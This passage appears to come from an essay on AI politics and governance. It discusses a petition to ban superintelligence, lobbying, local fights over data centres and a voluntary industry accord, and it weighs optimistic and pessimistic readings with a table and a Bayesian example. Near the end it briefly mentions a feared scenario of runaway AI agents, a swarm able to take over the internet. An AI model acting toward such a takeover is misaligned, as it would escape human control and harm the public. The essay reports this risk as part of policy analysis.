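The poll came just after the industry's own leaders had raised the alarm, and it didn't measure how many people would change their vote over AI. A public campaign from the year before didn't measure that either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, or about one in 80,000 worldwide, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No government has imposed the ban.

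The coalition is unusually broad. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September. By Olson's reasoning, the other side is still more likely to win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, while each of the 55% who favour a slowdown would gain little by paying for a campaign.

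People have more leverage over data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI needs. Communities across the United States have opposed them, mainly over electricity and utility costs. Unlike a petition, a town council's refusal to grant a permit withholds something a company wants. The company can try another town, but enough refusals would slow AI, even if the councils' reasons have nothing to do with runaway agents.

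### An early awakening, or promises among racers

An optimist can point out that all this happened before any known catastrophe. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and nine years passed before governments agreed on binding limits in Kyoto. With AI, the leaders of rival companies asked for restraint within eight weeks of the first big incident, and the two most powerful governments opened a channel within ten weeks. Weak commitments can become strong, as those on ozone did, and the accord mentions possible future laws.

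That comparison depends on the starting date. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Counting from then, it took 40 months to reach a one-page voluntary agreement. A pessimist would add that the agreement's signatories are the companies competing to develop AI, that they set their own standards and hire their own auditors, and that OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent on the day of the signing. Barrett's theory of treaties predicts a shallow agreement of this sort.

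The two readings predict different things by the end of 2028.

| | An early awakening | Promises among racers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Auditors publish what they find, and companies delay models because of it | Companies hire auditors on time, but the public learns little |
| American law | Congress lets officials block an unsafe model | Congress passes nothing, or mainly overrides state laws |
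| United States and China | A written agreement that each can check | More spoken assurances |
| European Union | High-risk duties begin on the new dates | Another postponement |
| The next serious incident | Rules become stricter | A new pledge, then less attention |

Some of these outcomes would be much more informative than others. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, and the companies have a 95% chance of hiring their auditors on time under the hopeful reading and an 85% chance under the other. If they do, confidence in the hopeful reading should rise only from 50% to 53%. If a law to block unsafe models has a 40% chance of passing within two years under the hopeful reading and a 5% chance under the other, its passage should raise that confidence from 50% to 89%, and two years without it should lower confidence to 39%. These numbers are invented, but whether the companies meet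 the 31 December deadline will get more news coverage than it deserves.

The parties' binding commitments up to December 2026 fit the pessimistic reading better, while the speed of their response fits the hopeful one better. Speed may matter more for AI than it did for climate. If Amodei's estimate is right, a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. The accord's minimum standards are due before then, but the postponed European duties are not.
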